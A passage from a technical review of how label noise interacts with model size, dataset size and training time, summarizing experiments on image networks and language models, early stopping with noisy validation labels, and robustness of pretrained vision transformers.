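| MNIST, 3,000 | Standard | Symmetric | 0%, 60% | 80%, 95% |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 | Standard | Symmetric | 20%, 40% | 60%, 80% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | Standard | Symmetric | 60% | |
| CIFAR-100, 50,000 | Standard | Symmetric | | 60% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | Standard | Class-conditional | | 40% |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 | Standard | Class-conditional | | 40% |
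| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 50,000 | ELR | Symmetric | | 40% |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100, 50,000 | DivideMix | Symmetric | 60% (CIFAR-10) | 60% (CIFAR-100) |

With symmetric noise and standard training, the ascent appears only when most labels are wrong, but with class-conditional noise it appears at 40%. The CIFAR-10 version of this noise relabels some trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes, deer as horses, and cats and dogs as each other. All the errors for a class fall on a single other class, so 40% is close to the 50% threshold.

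On the small MNIST and CIFAR-10 sets with the highest noise rates, the curve had two dips, and the lower one belonged to networks too small to fit their training data, so being unable to memorize helped. Vision transformers, a newer type of image network, also showed the final ascent on CIFAR-10.

Xue and colleagues also measured variance directly to test the explanation. They split the CIFAR-10 training set into five parts, trained a copy of the network on each and compared the outputs. Below 50% noise, the variance rose and fell once as width increased. At 60% and 80% noise, it rose, fell and then began to rise again beyond width 128 (twice the width of a standard ResNet), which matches the variance curve in the theorem.

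They also tested a common explanation of the second descent: a larger network can represent more functions, so training can find a smoother one, like the curve with the narrow spike. They trained small networks to tell dogs from airplanes and used several indirect measures of smoothness, including how far certain first-layer parameters moved during training. Wider networks learned smoother functions when the labels were correct, but rougher ones when 40% of the labels were wrong. With only two classes, 40% is again close to the 50% at which labels carry no information, so this result is weak evidence about milder noise.

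The density experiments include the only real-world label errors. Xue and colleagues trained a large network, InceptionResNet-v2, on Red Stanford Cars, a set of car photographs from Jiang and colleagues' collection of labeling errors from the web. Many of the web links were dead, so the noise rates were 29% and 71% instead of the intended 40% and 80%. The network's width is hard to change, so they varied only its density. Across their density experiments, more weights meant lower test loss when noise was low, and an intermediate density was best when noise was high. With 80% symmetric noise, the networks with the lowest loss kept a tenth of their weights, on MNIST with 8,192 hidden units and on CIFAR-10 with a width of only 11.

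The final ascent has also appeared outside supervised learning. *Unveiling Multiple Descents in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (2024) reports the same fall, rise, fall and rise in networks trained to reproduce their own inputs, when those inputs are noisy. In the most extreme case, every training sample was noisy. The paper suggests a link to label noise but does not analyze it.

### More data, stronger penalties and robust training

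In the theorem, $\kappa = \sigma^2 d/n$, so if $\lambda_0$ stays the same, doubling the number of examples halves the noise variance at every width. Xue and colleagues tested this by holding the noise rate fixed (80% on MNIST, 60% on the CIFAR sets) and adding examples. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the ascent weakened and then disappeared. On CIFAR-100, it persisted even with all 50,000 images. They suspect this is because CIFAR-100 has only 500 images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10.

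An ascent that disappears from a plot may only have moved to networks wider than anyone trained, as the double-descent peak does when data are added. Xue and colleagues concede that experiments can't rule this out, but they argue that their theorem does, because a large enough sample should remove the ascent completely. The formula supports a slightly weaker claim, because with any positive penalty the risk of very wide networks approaches $\kappa$ from below. Some rise therefore always remains, though it shrinks quickly as the sample grows. With $\lambda_0 = 0.05$, the risk climbs 0.092 from its lowest point when $\kappa = 0.64$, but only 0.005 when $\kappa = 0.1$, which takes 6.4 times as many examples.

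Stronger regularization makes the ascent more pronounced, and so do the two robust training methods. ELR, the early-learning regularization of Liu and colleagues, rewards a network for agreeing with the predictions it made before it began to memorize. DivideMix sets aside labels that are probably wrong and treats those images as unlabeled. With ELR, the ascent appeared at 40% noise on the full CIFAR-10 set, where standard training showed none even at 60%. DivideMix was less affected, with an ascent on CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10.

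This result is less bad for large models than it sounds. In the theorem, a tenfold stronger penalty lowers the best risk from 0.548 to 0.455, while the limit for very wide networks remains 0.64. The rise from the best risk to that limit therefore doubles without any network having to get worse. Xue and colleagues attribute the effect of ELR and DivideMix to the same cause, since both act like strong regularization. If they are right, a steeper ascent under ELR means that the choice of width matters more and that settings tuned on a small network may not suit a large one. It doesn't mean that a wide network is better off without ELR.

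### Loss, accuracy and training from scratch

Most of the evidence for the final ascent is about test loss, which can rise while accuracy holds. With ten classes and 60% symmetric noise, as in the earlier example, an ideal network would give the correct class a score of 0.40 and each other class 0.067, and it would classify every image correctly. Its squared error against the correct label (1 for the right class, 0 for the rest) would be about 0.40. If a wider network's scores scatter around these values with a standard deviation of 0.05, the squared error rises to about 0.425, but the correct class still almost always has the highest score. The theorem predicts this kind of added variance, which reduces accuracy only when the scatter is large enough to change which class has the highest score.

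The results on accuracy are mixed. On the full CIFAR-100 set, where the loss still showed the final ascent, Xue and colleagues note that accuracy followed a different pattern. In the density experiments with 80% noise, accuracy followed the same pattern as the loss, and the sparsest networks were the most accurate on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The case for harm to accuracy is therefore strongest where most labels are wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues measured test error directly in their image experiments, so the double-descent peak there is a drop in accuracy.

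The width experiments also train every network from scratch, on at most 50,000 images. Each network has to learn its features from data that includes wrong labels, so extra width gives it more capacity to fit those labels without giving it better features from other data. Neither the theorem nor these experiments cover pretrained models.

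## The case that the amount of data matters more than model size

On two of their three image datasets, Xue and colleagues eliminated the harm from extra width by adding training examples at the same noise rate. A third view, which goes much further, is that a model copes with wrong labels once it has trained on enough correct ones, and that larger models look more robust mainly because developers train them on more data.

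### Random errors partly cancel

Each parameter update averages the gradients of a batch, often a few dozen to a few hundred examples. Gradients from correctly labeled examples point in similar directions, so their sum grows in proportion to their number, while the sum of $m$ unrelated gradients from random label errors grows only as $\sqrt{m}$. Doubling the batch should therefore improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about 1.4.

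*Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (Peng and Jin, 2025) measured how much the gradients of correct and corrupted examples agree in GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. Some of the tokens (words or pieces of words) it was learning to predict were replaced with random ones. At the start of training, the gradients of two correct examples had an average similarity of 0.52, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. For two corrupted examples it was 0.001. With half the tokens corrupted, the combined correct gradient was 2.96 times as large as the combined corrupted one in batches of four, and 3.83 times as large in batches of eight. A ten-class problem should show less cancellation, because two random errors would agree about one time in ten, while two random errors among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens almost never agree.

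Batch size also affected whether training converged. With a third of the tokens wrong, GPT-2 failed to converge until Peng and Jin doubled the batch size, and with half of them wrong, they increased it twelvefold.

With a large enough batch, the cancellation is complete. Suppose that for every correct label the training set also contains $k$ labels drawn at random from all $C$ classes. The average loss is then

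$$\frac{1}{1+k}\Big(\text{loss on the correct label} \;+\; k \times \text{average loss over all } C \text{ classes}\Big).$$

The second term is smallest when the model gives every class the same probability, so random labels make the model less confident without favoring any wrong class. With ten classes and $k=10$, the best possible model gives the correct class a probability of 18% and each of the others 9%, and it still classifies everything correctly.

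Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained a small network on handwritten digits with this averaged loss, which imitates an infinitely large batch. Accuracy did not fall as $k$ rose. With actual noisy labels it did fall, but less with larger batches (they tried sizes from 32 to 256). They concluded that label noise effectively shrinks the batch. The best learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also fell as noise rose, as it usually does when batches are smaller.

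### What a noisy label is worth

Training on randomly wrong labels is also like training on fewer correct ones. With two classes and a fraction $e$ of the labels wrong, the errors reduce the signal to $1-2e$ of its original size, as in the simple classifier discussed earlier, while the scatter stays about the same. The signal-to-noise ratio from $D$ labels is then proportional to $(1-2e)\sqrt{D}$, the same as from $D(1-2e)^2$ correct labels. If 20% of 10,000 labels are wrong, the set is about as useful as 3,600 correct labels, and if 40% are wrong, about as useful as 400.

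For more classes, *Who Said What* (2017) uses mutual information, a measure of how much a noisy label reveals about the true class. By this measure, 60,000 handwritten digits with only 20% of their labels correct provide as much information as about 1,150 correctly labeled digits. In an experiment, training on about 1,000 correct labels gave similar results to training on the noisy set, which contained 12,000 correct labels, roughly twelve times as many. The number of correct labels is therefore not enough to predict performance, because a model also has to distinguish them from the wrong ones.

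### Adding wrong labels or replacing correct ones

Most experimenters create label noise by replacing correct labels with wrong ones, so a higher noise rate also means fewer correct labels. Rolnick and colleagues instead kept a fixed set of correct labels and added wrong ones. If both designs start with 10,000 correct labels in ten classes, they produce very different training sets at the same noise rate. The last two columns of this table apply the mutual-information formula.

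| Noise rate | Correct / wrong labels when adding | Correct / wrong labels when replacing | Worth when adding | Worth when replacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 / 0 | 10,000 / 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 50% | 10,000 / 10,000 | 5,000 / 5,000 | about 4,400 | about 2,200 |
| 80% | 10,000 / 40,000 | 2,000 / 8,000 | about 960 | about 190 |

At 80% noise, the adding design's training set is worth five times as much as the other design's because it is five times as large. The same model may therefore look robust in one design and fragile in the other. By this estimate, adding wrong labels still does a lot of damage, even though it removes no correct ones.

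Rolnick and colleagues added up to 100 randomly labeled images for each correctly labeled one. At the maximum, about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, because some random labels were right by chance, and each wrong class had about 10. The noise rate was 89%, just under the 90% expected from purely random labels with ten classes. A network with four convolutional layers still reached 91% accuracy on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a 101-layer network reached 85% with ten random labels per correct one. On ImageNet, an 18-layer network trained with five random labels per correct one had the right class among its top five guesses 70% of the time. For each noise level, they tried four learning rates and kept the best, which favors the noisy runs a little.

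They also varied the number of correct labels. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with 10 random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. The two-class formula predicts something close to this. If $n$ correct labels come with $kn$ random ones, the training set has $(1+k)n$ labels, and a share $1/(1+k)$ of the signal survives. The set is therefore worth

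$$(1+k)\,n \times \frac{1}{(1+k)^2} = \frac{n}{1+k}$$

correct labels. Going from $k=10$ to $k=50$ should multiply the requirement by $51/11$, or about 4.6, and the observed factor was 5. Once the network had enough correct labels, accuracy leveled off, and further data brought little.

*Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) made a similar trade, replacing part of CIFAR-10's clean training set with noisily labeled images. When ten noisy examples replaced each clean one, test accuracy rose with the noise rate because the number of correct labels also grew.

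### One model on three sizes of ImageNet

Peng and Jin offer striking recent evidence that the amount of data matters more than model size. They trained ViT-Base, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, from scratch on 10, 100 and all 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The full set has 1.28 million images. They increased the planned amount of training so that the model would see correct labels as often as in the run without wrong labels. They also trained on the full set with a fixed amount of training, so that wrong labels replaced correct ones.

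| Wrong labels per 100 correct | Noise rate | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes | 1,000 classes, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 62.3% | 64.5% | 73.8% | 73.8% |
| 10 | 9% | 62.5% | 63.4% | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| 30 | 23% | 58.9% | 57.6% | 73.6% | 72.3% |
| 50 | 33% | 54.6% | 57.2% | 73.7% | 71.9% |
| 100 | 50% | 50.8% | 45.9% | 74.8% | 71.1% |

When half the training labels were wrong, accuracy fell by almost 19 points on 100 classes but rose by one point on 1,000 classes. Peng and Jin attribute the rise to extra compute, since that run made 600 passes through the data and the clean run made 300. They don't report a clean run of 600 passes, which might have done even better. With compute held fixed, the same noise lowered accuracy by only 2.7 points.

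The drop on 100 classes is harder to interpret. Noisy training on the smaller sets was unstable, so Peng and Jin used larger batches there and cut the number of passes in proportion. They write that this kept the exposure to correct labels constant. That holds for GPT-2, whose schedule is measured in updates, but the image schedules are measured in passes, and a larger batch doesn't put more images into a pass. If a pass has its usual meaning, the noisiest run on 100 classes showed the model the correct label of each image about 75 times, against 300 in the clean run. It also made an eighth as many updates as the clean run.

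Accuracy on 100 classes closely tracks the number of times each correct label was used in training. The runs with 23% and 33% noise both used each correct label about 150 times, and they scored 57.6% and 57.2%. The run that used each one 75 times scored 45.9%. Much of the drop in accuracy could therefore come from shorter training.

A fairer comparison is between 10 and 1,000 classes at 33% noise, where both runs made 450 passes with the same batch size. Accuracy fell by 7.7 points with 10 classes and by 0.1 points with 1,000. This supports the data view, but Peng and Jin acknowledge that the number of classes changed together with the amount of data. ImageNet has roughly 1,300 images per class, so the larger set doesn't have more correct labels for each class, but its wrong labels are spread over more classes. At 50% noise, the correct label is 9 times as common as any particular wrong one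 with 10 classes, and 999 times as common with 1,000. By the mutual-information formula, a label keeps 22% of its information with 10 classes and 40% with 1,000.

Peng and Jin say they introduced label errors dynamically, which suggests that they drew a new label for an image each time it came up. If so, over 600 passes an image would appear with its correct label about 300 times and with any particular wrong label less than once on average, so even a model that memorized every image would learn the right answers. But with a fixed budget and 9.1% wrong labels, training accuracy was 92.7%, and no model could beat 90.9% on freshly drawn random labels. Either they scored training accuracy against the correct labels, or the wrong labels stayed fixed.

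### Different sizes on the same data

Peng and Jin used one model size on ImageNet, so their results can't show that size matters less than data. Showing that requires changing the model while holding the data fixed, which Rolnick and colleagues roughly did. With 100 random labels per correct one, a perceptron (a network with no hidden layers) fell to 40% accuracy on handwritten digits. Networks with one to four hidden layers declined more slowly, and the convolutional network held up best. On CIFAR-10, the 101-layer network lost accuracy more slowly than networks with four and six layers. Rolnick and colleagues concluded that larger architectures tend to be more robust.

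All of these networks had the same training data, so the amount of data can't explain the differences. But the type of network changed along with its size. Convolutional networks reuse the same weights across the whole image, so they can be more accurate than fully connected networks with more parameters. The comparison shows that the choice of model matters, but the differences may come from the type of network rather than its parameter count.

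In *From Theory to Decision Rule*, Xu, James and Ryu (2026) found that model size had almost no effect in a medical task. They trained six image networks, with 8 to 89 million parameters, to detect cancer in microscope images of lymph nodes. Each network had at most 50 expert labels and up to 50,000 labels from an AI model. Their best scores ranged only from 0.841 to 0.865 on AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random cancerous image above a random healthy one, and the AI labeler scored 0.84. The largest network did best and the smallest came second. Size made little difference because all the networks ended up close to their labeler, whose errors were systematic and so did not average out.

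If size and label quality really had separate effects, a formula for the loss could give each its own term. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, propose one for language models:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}\,Q^{g}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, $Q$ the share of undamaged text samples, and the other letters are constants. In this formula, damaged data add the same amount to the loss at every model size. Subramanyam and colleagues trained only one size for each task, however, so they assumed this separation and did not test it.

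Their fit does support the sample-size part of the argument. The damaged samples had half their tokens swapped for random ones. For next-token prediction, the fitted $b$ and $g$ were both about 0.40, so halving $Q$ hurts performance about as much as halving $D$. A billion tokens with half the samples damaged were about as useful as half a billion clean ones.

Other experiments show size effects that this formula leaves out. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) inserted random tokens into the training text of language models with 472 million to 5.2 billion parameters. At the same noise rate, training diverged more often in the larger models. Most of this effect came from depth, while widening the models made little difference. A 35-layer model diverged in 15% of runs with only 5% noise. The inserted tokens came from a set of five, so these errors had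 less chance to cancel than errors spread over a whole vocabulary. The study measured whether training stayed stable, not how well a finished model ignores wrong labels.

Liu and Lu also kept the training data the same as they made the networks larger in their modular-addition experiments. Past a certain size, larger networks did at least as well as smaller ones despite the wrong labels, but that size depended on the strength of the regularization. In some settings accuracy did not change steadily with size, and Liu and Lu suggest that tuning the regularization may then help more than adding parameters.

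Gradient averaging also can't rule out an effect of size late in training. The gradients from wrong labels cancel across different images, but a fixed wrong label pushes the network in the same direction every time its image comes up, so a large enough network can still memorize it. Rolnick and colleagues mostly reused the same images with many conflicting labels, which no network can fit all at once. However, when they drew new images for the wrong labels in a test with 2,500 correctly labeled digits, accuracy was essentially the same.

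## Does the answer depend on when training stops?

A model trained on noisy labels learns the general pattern at one speed and memorizes exceptions to it at another. Model size can change both speeds, so two models of different sizes may be at different stages after the same number of epochs (passes through the training data).

### Two speeds

The linear model from the benign-overfitting theorems, with $n$ examples, $p$ features and class separation $\|\mu\|$, makes the two speeds explicit. Suppose a linear classifier starts from zero and minimizes squared error by gradient descent. Each step closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap between predictions and labels. For the part of the labels that follows the true classes, this fraction is proportional to about $\|\mu\|^2 + p/n$. For the part peculiar to single examples, such as a wrong label, it is proportional to about $p/n$ when features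 far outnumber examples. The pattern is therefore faster by a factor of about

$$1 + \frac{n\|\mu\|^2}{p}.$$

| Case | Speed for the pattern | Speed for exceptions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples, 10,000 features, $\|\mu\|^2 = 100$ | 110 | 10 | 11 |
| Twice the features, same signal | 120 | 20 | 6 |
| Twice the features, twice the signal | 220 | 20 | 11 |
| Twice the examples | 105 | 5 | 21 |

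Adding features without adding signal mostly speeds up memorization. If the signal grows with the features, the larger model goes through the same stages in half the time, so it is further along after the same number of epochs. Adding examples slows memorization but hardly affects how quickly the model learns the pattern.

The invented learning curves below show how this can affect a comparison of two models. Both models train on the same noisy labels, and the numbers are accuracy on a correctly labeled test set.

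| Epoch | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 74% |
| 3 | 70% | 84% |
| 10 | 80% | 78% |
| 30 | 77% | 68% |
| 100 | 70% | 66% |

At epoch 3 the large model leads by 14 points, and at epoch 30 it trails by 9. If each model stops at its own best epoch, the large one leads by 4 points. A researcher could correctly report any of these results as a comparison of two sizes on the same data.

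### How size changed the speeds in experiments

Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% symmetric noise and tracked correct and wrong labels separately. The epoch numbers are large because the learning rate was very low.

| Layers | Parameters (millions) | Fits only correct labels until | Memorizes quickly from | Test loss after that |
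|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 | epoch 300 | about epoch 30,000 | rises |
| 5 | 9.2 | epoch 100 | about epoch 1,000 | levels off |
| 7 | 14.4 | epoch 100 | about epoch 1,000 | rises, then falls from epoch 7,000 |

The five-layer network left the first stage three times as early as the three-layer one but reached fast memorization thirty times as early. Going from five to seven layers changed neither time. Depth and width grew together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. By the end, all three networks had fit the correct and the wrong labels about equally well, but only the largest recovered on test data.

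In theory, a wider network can also overfit later. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, analyzed networks with $m$ hidden units that start from small weights and learn to predict a noisy number. The time needed to learn the useful features did not depend on $m$, but serious overfitting began only after a time proportional to $m$, so a network twice as wide could train twice as long before it seriously overfit. If training continued past that point, the network fit all the noise and lost the features it had learned.

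The two results are compatible because Montanari and Urbani increased the number of examples in proportion to the network's width, while Kubo and colleagues used the same 50,000 images for every network. The speed ratio above also improves with more examples and worsens with more features.

### Best epoch and last epoch

Wen and colleagues' width experiment shows how much the stopping point matters. They trained WideResNet16, an image network with adjustable width, on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels flipped. They used seven width factors from 1 to 4, a roughly sixteenfold range in parameters, and trained each network four times, for 200 epochs each time.

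Accuracy at the best epoch was nearly the same at every width, but accuracy at the last epoch rose with width, most steeply among the narrow networks. Larger networks were therefore noticeably more robust to label noise only when judged by the last epoch. The ranking at that point is the reverse of the one in the invented curves, so larger models don't always lose more accuracy from long training.

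Wen and colleagues had expected both results from their theorem. In the theorem, fitting every wrong label creates an error floor that falls as parameters are added, and stopping early avoids this floor at any ratio of parameters to examples.

Wider networks are usually more accurate when all the labels are correct. If that was true here, the flat best-epoch curve means that the wrong labels lowered the wider networks' accuracy more. Wen and colleagues ran this width series only at 20% noise, so the drop from a clean-label run is unknown.

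### When longer training helps again

In the same experiment, test accuracy fell in the middle of training and then partly recovered. Nakkiran and colleagues had described this pattern in 2019 as double descent over training time. In their ResNet18 networks, trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, the effect of further training depended on size:

- In small networks that never fit the whole training set, test error fell throughout.
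- In medium networks that could only just fit it, test error fell and then rose, so stopping early was best.
- In large networks, test error fell, rose and then fell again.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this with effective model complexity, which grows with training time as well as with size. Training a large network for long enough therefore takes it past the interpolation threshold, just as widening it does. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) found a similar cutoff in convolutional networks at the same noise rate. Only networks beyond a certain width showed the second descent, and narrower ones could not reduce their test error within 4,000 epochs.

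Waiting for the second descent helps only if error falls lower than it did in the first. In *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, Stephenson and Lee (2021) trained ResNet18 at several widths with 0% to 10% random labels, ten times per setting. At the standard width of 64, error was lowest at the end of training when noise was between 2.5% and 5%. At width 92, this range extended to 7.5%. The wider network could therefore train to the end under slightly more noise, but at 10% noise both networks did better if stopped at the first dip. Networks of width 4 and 32 showed little or no double descent at any of these noise rates.

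Stephenson and Lee doubt that effective complexity is the cause. Partway through training, they replaced the final layer's weights with an estimate of the values those weights would reach with endless training. The rise in test error disappeared, and the error was lower than with standard training at every nonzero noise rate they tried, up to 40%. They suggest instead that some useful features are slow to learn and only help late in training.

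### Do larger language models memorize sooner?

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, measured memorization speed across a much wider range of model sizes, but in language models and without planting wrong labels. They trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters on about 103 million tokens of text, and counted a token as memorized if it was the model's top prediction in its context. Larger models needed fewer passes through the text to memorize 90% of it, even at the same learning rate. They also memorized more before their performance on held-out text began to worsen, and they forgot less. The one exception was that, among models trained to fill in masked words on this dataset, smaller ones memorized roughly the first 60% faster.

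This definition mixes the two speeds. A model can predict "York" after "New" without having memorized that sentence, and larger models are better at such guesses. A model can't guess a randomly wrong label, so the result doesn't show that larger models memorize wrong labels sooner.

Exact recall of long passages is a stricter test. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that larger models reproduce more of their training text word for word. *Democratizing AI* (2025) trained finished models further on 200 documents. After six passes, models with 1 to 13 billion parameters had memorized less than 1% of the documents on average, while two 70-billion-parameter models had memorized 47% and 67%. A 405-billion-parameter model learned the documents more slowly than the 70-billion ones, probably because all the models used the same training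 settings, which may not have suited the largest.

The most recent test, *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), confirms that larger models forget less but contradicts the finding that they memorize faster. It used the Pythia models, which have public checkpoints from throughout training, at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. A difference in method could explain the disagreement. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues sampled passages that each finished model could recite and measured when the model had learned them, while Tirumala and colleagues measured how soon a model could predict most of its training text. A large model could memorize many more passages without learning any one of them earlier.

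*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that the total amount a model memorizes levels off near its capacity, so a larger dataset leaves less room for each example. None of these experiments settles how model size affects how fast language models memorize wrong labels. The best interpretation is that larger models can memorize more exceptions and retain them longer.

### Finding the best epoch without clean labels

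Developers usually find the best epoch to stop at by testing the model after each epoch on held-out examples, called a validation set. But if all the available labels come from the same noisy source, the validation labels will be noisy too.

With symmetric noise this causes surprisingly little trouble. Let $a$ be a model's clean accuracy, $e$ the noise rate and $C$ the number of classes. When the model is right, the noisy label agrees with it with probability $1-e$. When it is wrong, the noisy label happens to name the same wrong class with probability $e/(C-1)$. The accuracy on noisy validation labels is therefore

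$$(1-e)\,a + \frac{e\,(1-a)}{C-1} \;=\; \frac{e}{C-1} + a\left(1 - \frac{eC}{C-1}\right).$$

This is a straight line in $a$, and it slopes upward as long as $e < (C-1)/C$, which is also the condition for the correct label to remain the most common. The checkpoint with the highest noisy accuracy then also has the highest clean accuracy. In Baygorrea and Gomes's run with 60% noise and ten classes, clean accuracy peaked at 94.8% and ended at 43.0%. On noisy validation labels, the peak and final checkpoints would score about 38.3% and 21.0%. These scores are lower but still rank the two checkpoints correctly. This works only if the validation images are kept out of training, because a network that has memorized an image's wrong label will be scored as correct for repeating it.

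Toner and Storkey (2024) proved this result in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* and checked it on handwritten digits with 36% symmetric noise. The network's scores across epochs fell almost exactly on the predicted line.

The formula assumes a very large validation set. At 60% noise the slope is one third, so a one-point difference in clean accuracy shrinks to a third of a point, while the random error grows. Estimating the peak accuracy in the example as precisely as with clean labels would take about 43 times as many validation images. *Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* (2020) compared stopping based on 6,000 held-out images with a stopping rule that needs no held-out images. Accuracy was about 2 to 7 points higher with the rule, and the paper suggests that small validation sets make the stopping point too variable. Holding out examples also leaves fewer for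 training. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) gives this as a reason its rule beat held-out validation at noise rates from 20% to 60%.

Toner and Storkey also tested using noisy validation labels to decide when to stop, on ten noisy datasets with six training losses each, including several kinds of non-symmetric label noise. In 93% of the settings, this did as well as stopping with clean validation labels, to within run-to-run variation. On handwritten digits with symmetric noise and the standard loss, it gave 88.4% accuracy, against 34.2% for training to the end.

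In their CIFAR-10 experiments with class-conditional noise, training to the end also beat early stopping with all six losses, by 0.2 to 7.9 points even when the validation labels were clean. Early stopping ended training after ten epochs without improvement, so it may have missed a later, higher peak. Toner and Storkey warn that double descent can cause this when noise is low. Such a rule is most likely to hurt large models that would recover late in training.

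### Why predictable errors mislead the validation set

Toner and Storkey proved that symmetric noise, below its threshold, is the only kind for which noisy validation always picks the right checkpoint. Under other kinds, some mistakes raise noisy accuracy more than others. Suppose that 42% of each class carries the label of one particular other class, its partner. If a model gives the correct class for a share $a$ of the examples and the partner class for a share $b$, its noisy accuracy is $0.58a + 0.42b$. A model that is right on 80% of examples and never predicts the partner class when it is wrong scores 46.4%. A model that has learned to reproduce the label noise, with 58% correct answers and 42% partner answers, scores 51.3%. Noisy validation therefore picks the second model, although its clean accuracy is 22 points lower.

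Toner and Storkey found a failure of this size in decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no questions. With 42% of the labels swapped between pairs of classes, choosing the tree depth by accuracy on noisy validation labels gave a tree 18 points less accurate on clean labels than the best depth. A neural network trained on the same data did not have this problem. Its accuracy on noisy and clean labels peaked at almost the same epoch. It is unclear why neural networks do so well here. Toner and Storkey's theory guarantees that choosing by noisy labels works if one of the checkpoints is the ideal classifier, but training rarely produces one.

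Even neural networks failed once the noise was strong enough that the correct label was no longer the most common. Predictable errors can cause this at a low overall noise rate, as with the closed-top 4s. For example, a validation set of 1,000 digits might include 100 closed-top 4s, 80 of which annotators labeled as 9s, with all other labels correct. An early checkpoint classifies every closed-top 4 correctly and misclassifies 30 of the other digits. A later checkpoint has learned to classify closed-top 4s as 9s and makes the same 30 mistakes on the other digits.

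| Checkpoint | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on the annotators' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 97% | 89% |
| Late | 87% | 95% |

Only 8% of the labels are wrong, but the late checkpoint scores higher on the validation set. Collecting more validation labels from the same annotators would make choosing the wrong checkpoint more certain. A strong model that trains on a weaker model's labels has the same problem if the weaker model also labels the validation set.

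## Pretrained image models of different sizes

Most of the width experiments so far started from random weights. Only a few studies have varied the size of a pretrained model under controlled label noise, and their results seem to conflict at first.

### Higher accuracy, but not a smaller drop

In *Balancing Accuracy, Calibration, and Efficiency in Active Learning with Vision Transformers*, Mots'oehli, Mogale and Baek (2025) fine-tuned seven image transformers, all pretrained on ImageNet, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 0% to 90% symmetric label noise. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts a picture into square patches and processes them as a sequence, as a language model does with words. ViT-L/32 is the Large version with patches 32 pixels wide. Large has about 303 million parameters and Base (ViT-B) has about 86 million. Three of the seven models were Swin transformers (Tiny, Small and Base),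 which compare patches mainly within small windows.

The table gives accuracy on correctly labeled test pictures, with drops computed before rounding.

| Model | CIFAR-10, no noise | CIFAR-10, 80% noise | Drop | CIFAR-100, no noise | CIFAR-100, 80% noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 88.3% | 76.9% | 11.4 | 62.2% | 43.6% | 18.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 92.6% | 78.5% | 14.1 | 70.8% | 54.8% | 16.0 |
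| ViT-L/32 | 94.6% | 84.1% | 10.5 | 76.5% | 60.1% | 16.4 |
| ViT-L/16 | 94.2% | 81.3% | 13.0 | 75.9% | 55.4% | 20.5 |
| Swin-Tiny | 84.9% | 75.2% | 9.6 | 59.8% | 43.7% | 16.1 |
| Swin-Small | 89.4% | 80.0% | 9.3 | 64.2% | 51.3% | 12.9 |
| Swin-Base | 90.1% | 82.3% | 7.8 | 65.9% | 53.5% | 12.4 |

Mots'oehli and colleagues conclude that larger ViTs are generally more robust to label noise, and this is true when robustness is measured by accuracy. Large ViTs were more accurate than Base ViTs with the same patch size in 35 of 36 comparisons (two datasets, two patch sizes and nine nonzero noise rates). On CIFAR-100, ViT-L/32 trained with 70% noise was more accurate (64.9%) than ViT-B/32 trained with none (62.2%).

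Compared with training on correct labels, Large lost less accuracy than Base in only 19 of the 36 comparisons (15 of 18 on CIFAR-10 but 4 of 18 on CIFAR-100). On CIFAR-100, ViT-L/16 lost more than ViT-B/16 at every noise rate, and its accuracy lead shrank from 5.1 points with correct labels to 0.6 at 80% noise. The larger models look even worse if we measure how many times their error multiplied. At 80% noise on CIFAR-10, the error of ViT-L/32 roughly tripled (5.4% to 15.9%), while that of ViT-B/32 doubled (11.7% to 23.1%).

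Whether the Swin models look less robust than the ViTs also depends on the measure. At 80% noise on CIFAR-10, every Swin model lost less accuracy than every ViT, and at 90% Swin-Base was the most accurate of all seven models, though Mots'oehli and colleagues call the Swin models less robust at all noise rates. Within the Swin family, size helped by both measures, since Base was more accurate than Tiny and also lost less accuracy at 40% and 80% noise on both datasets.

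Parameter count can't explain the gap between ViT-L/32 and ViT-L/16, which have almost the same number of parameters. ViT-L/16 uses patches half as wide, so it processes four times as many per image, and it took 2.5 times as long to train. Yet ViT-L/32 was more accurate at every noise rate on both datasets. Its lead grew from about half a point with correct labels to 2.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on CIFAR-100 at 80% noise. Mots'oehli and colleagues found this unexpected, because smaller patches did help the Base models. The extra computation per image may make wrong labels easier to fit. The two models also come from separate pretraining runs, so their features may differ for reasons unrelated to size.

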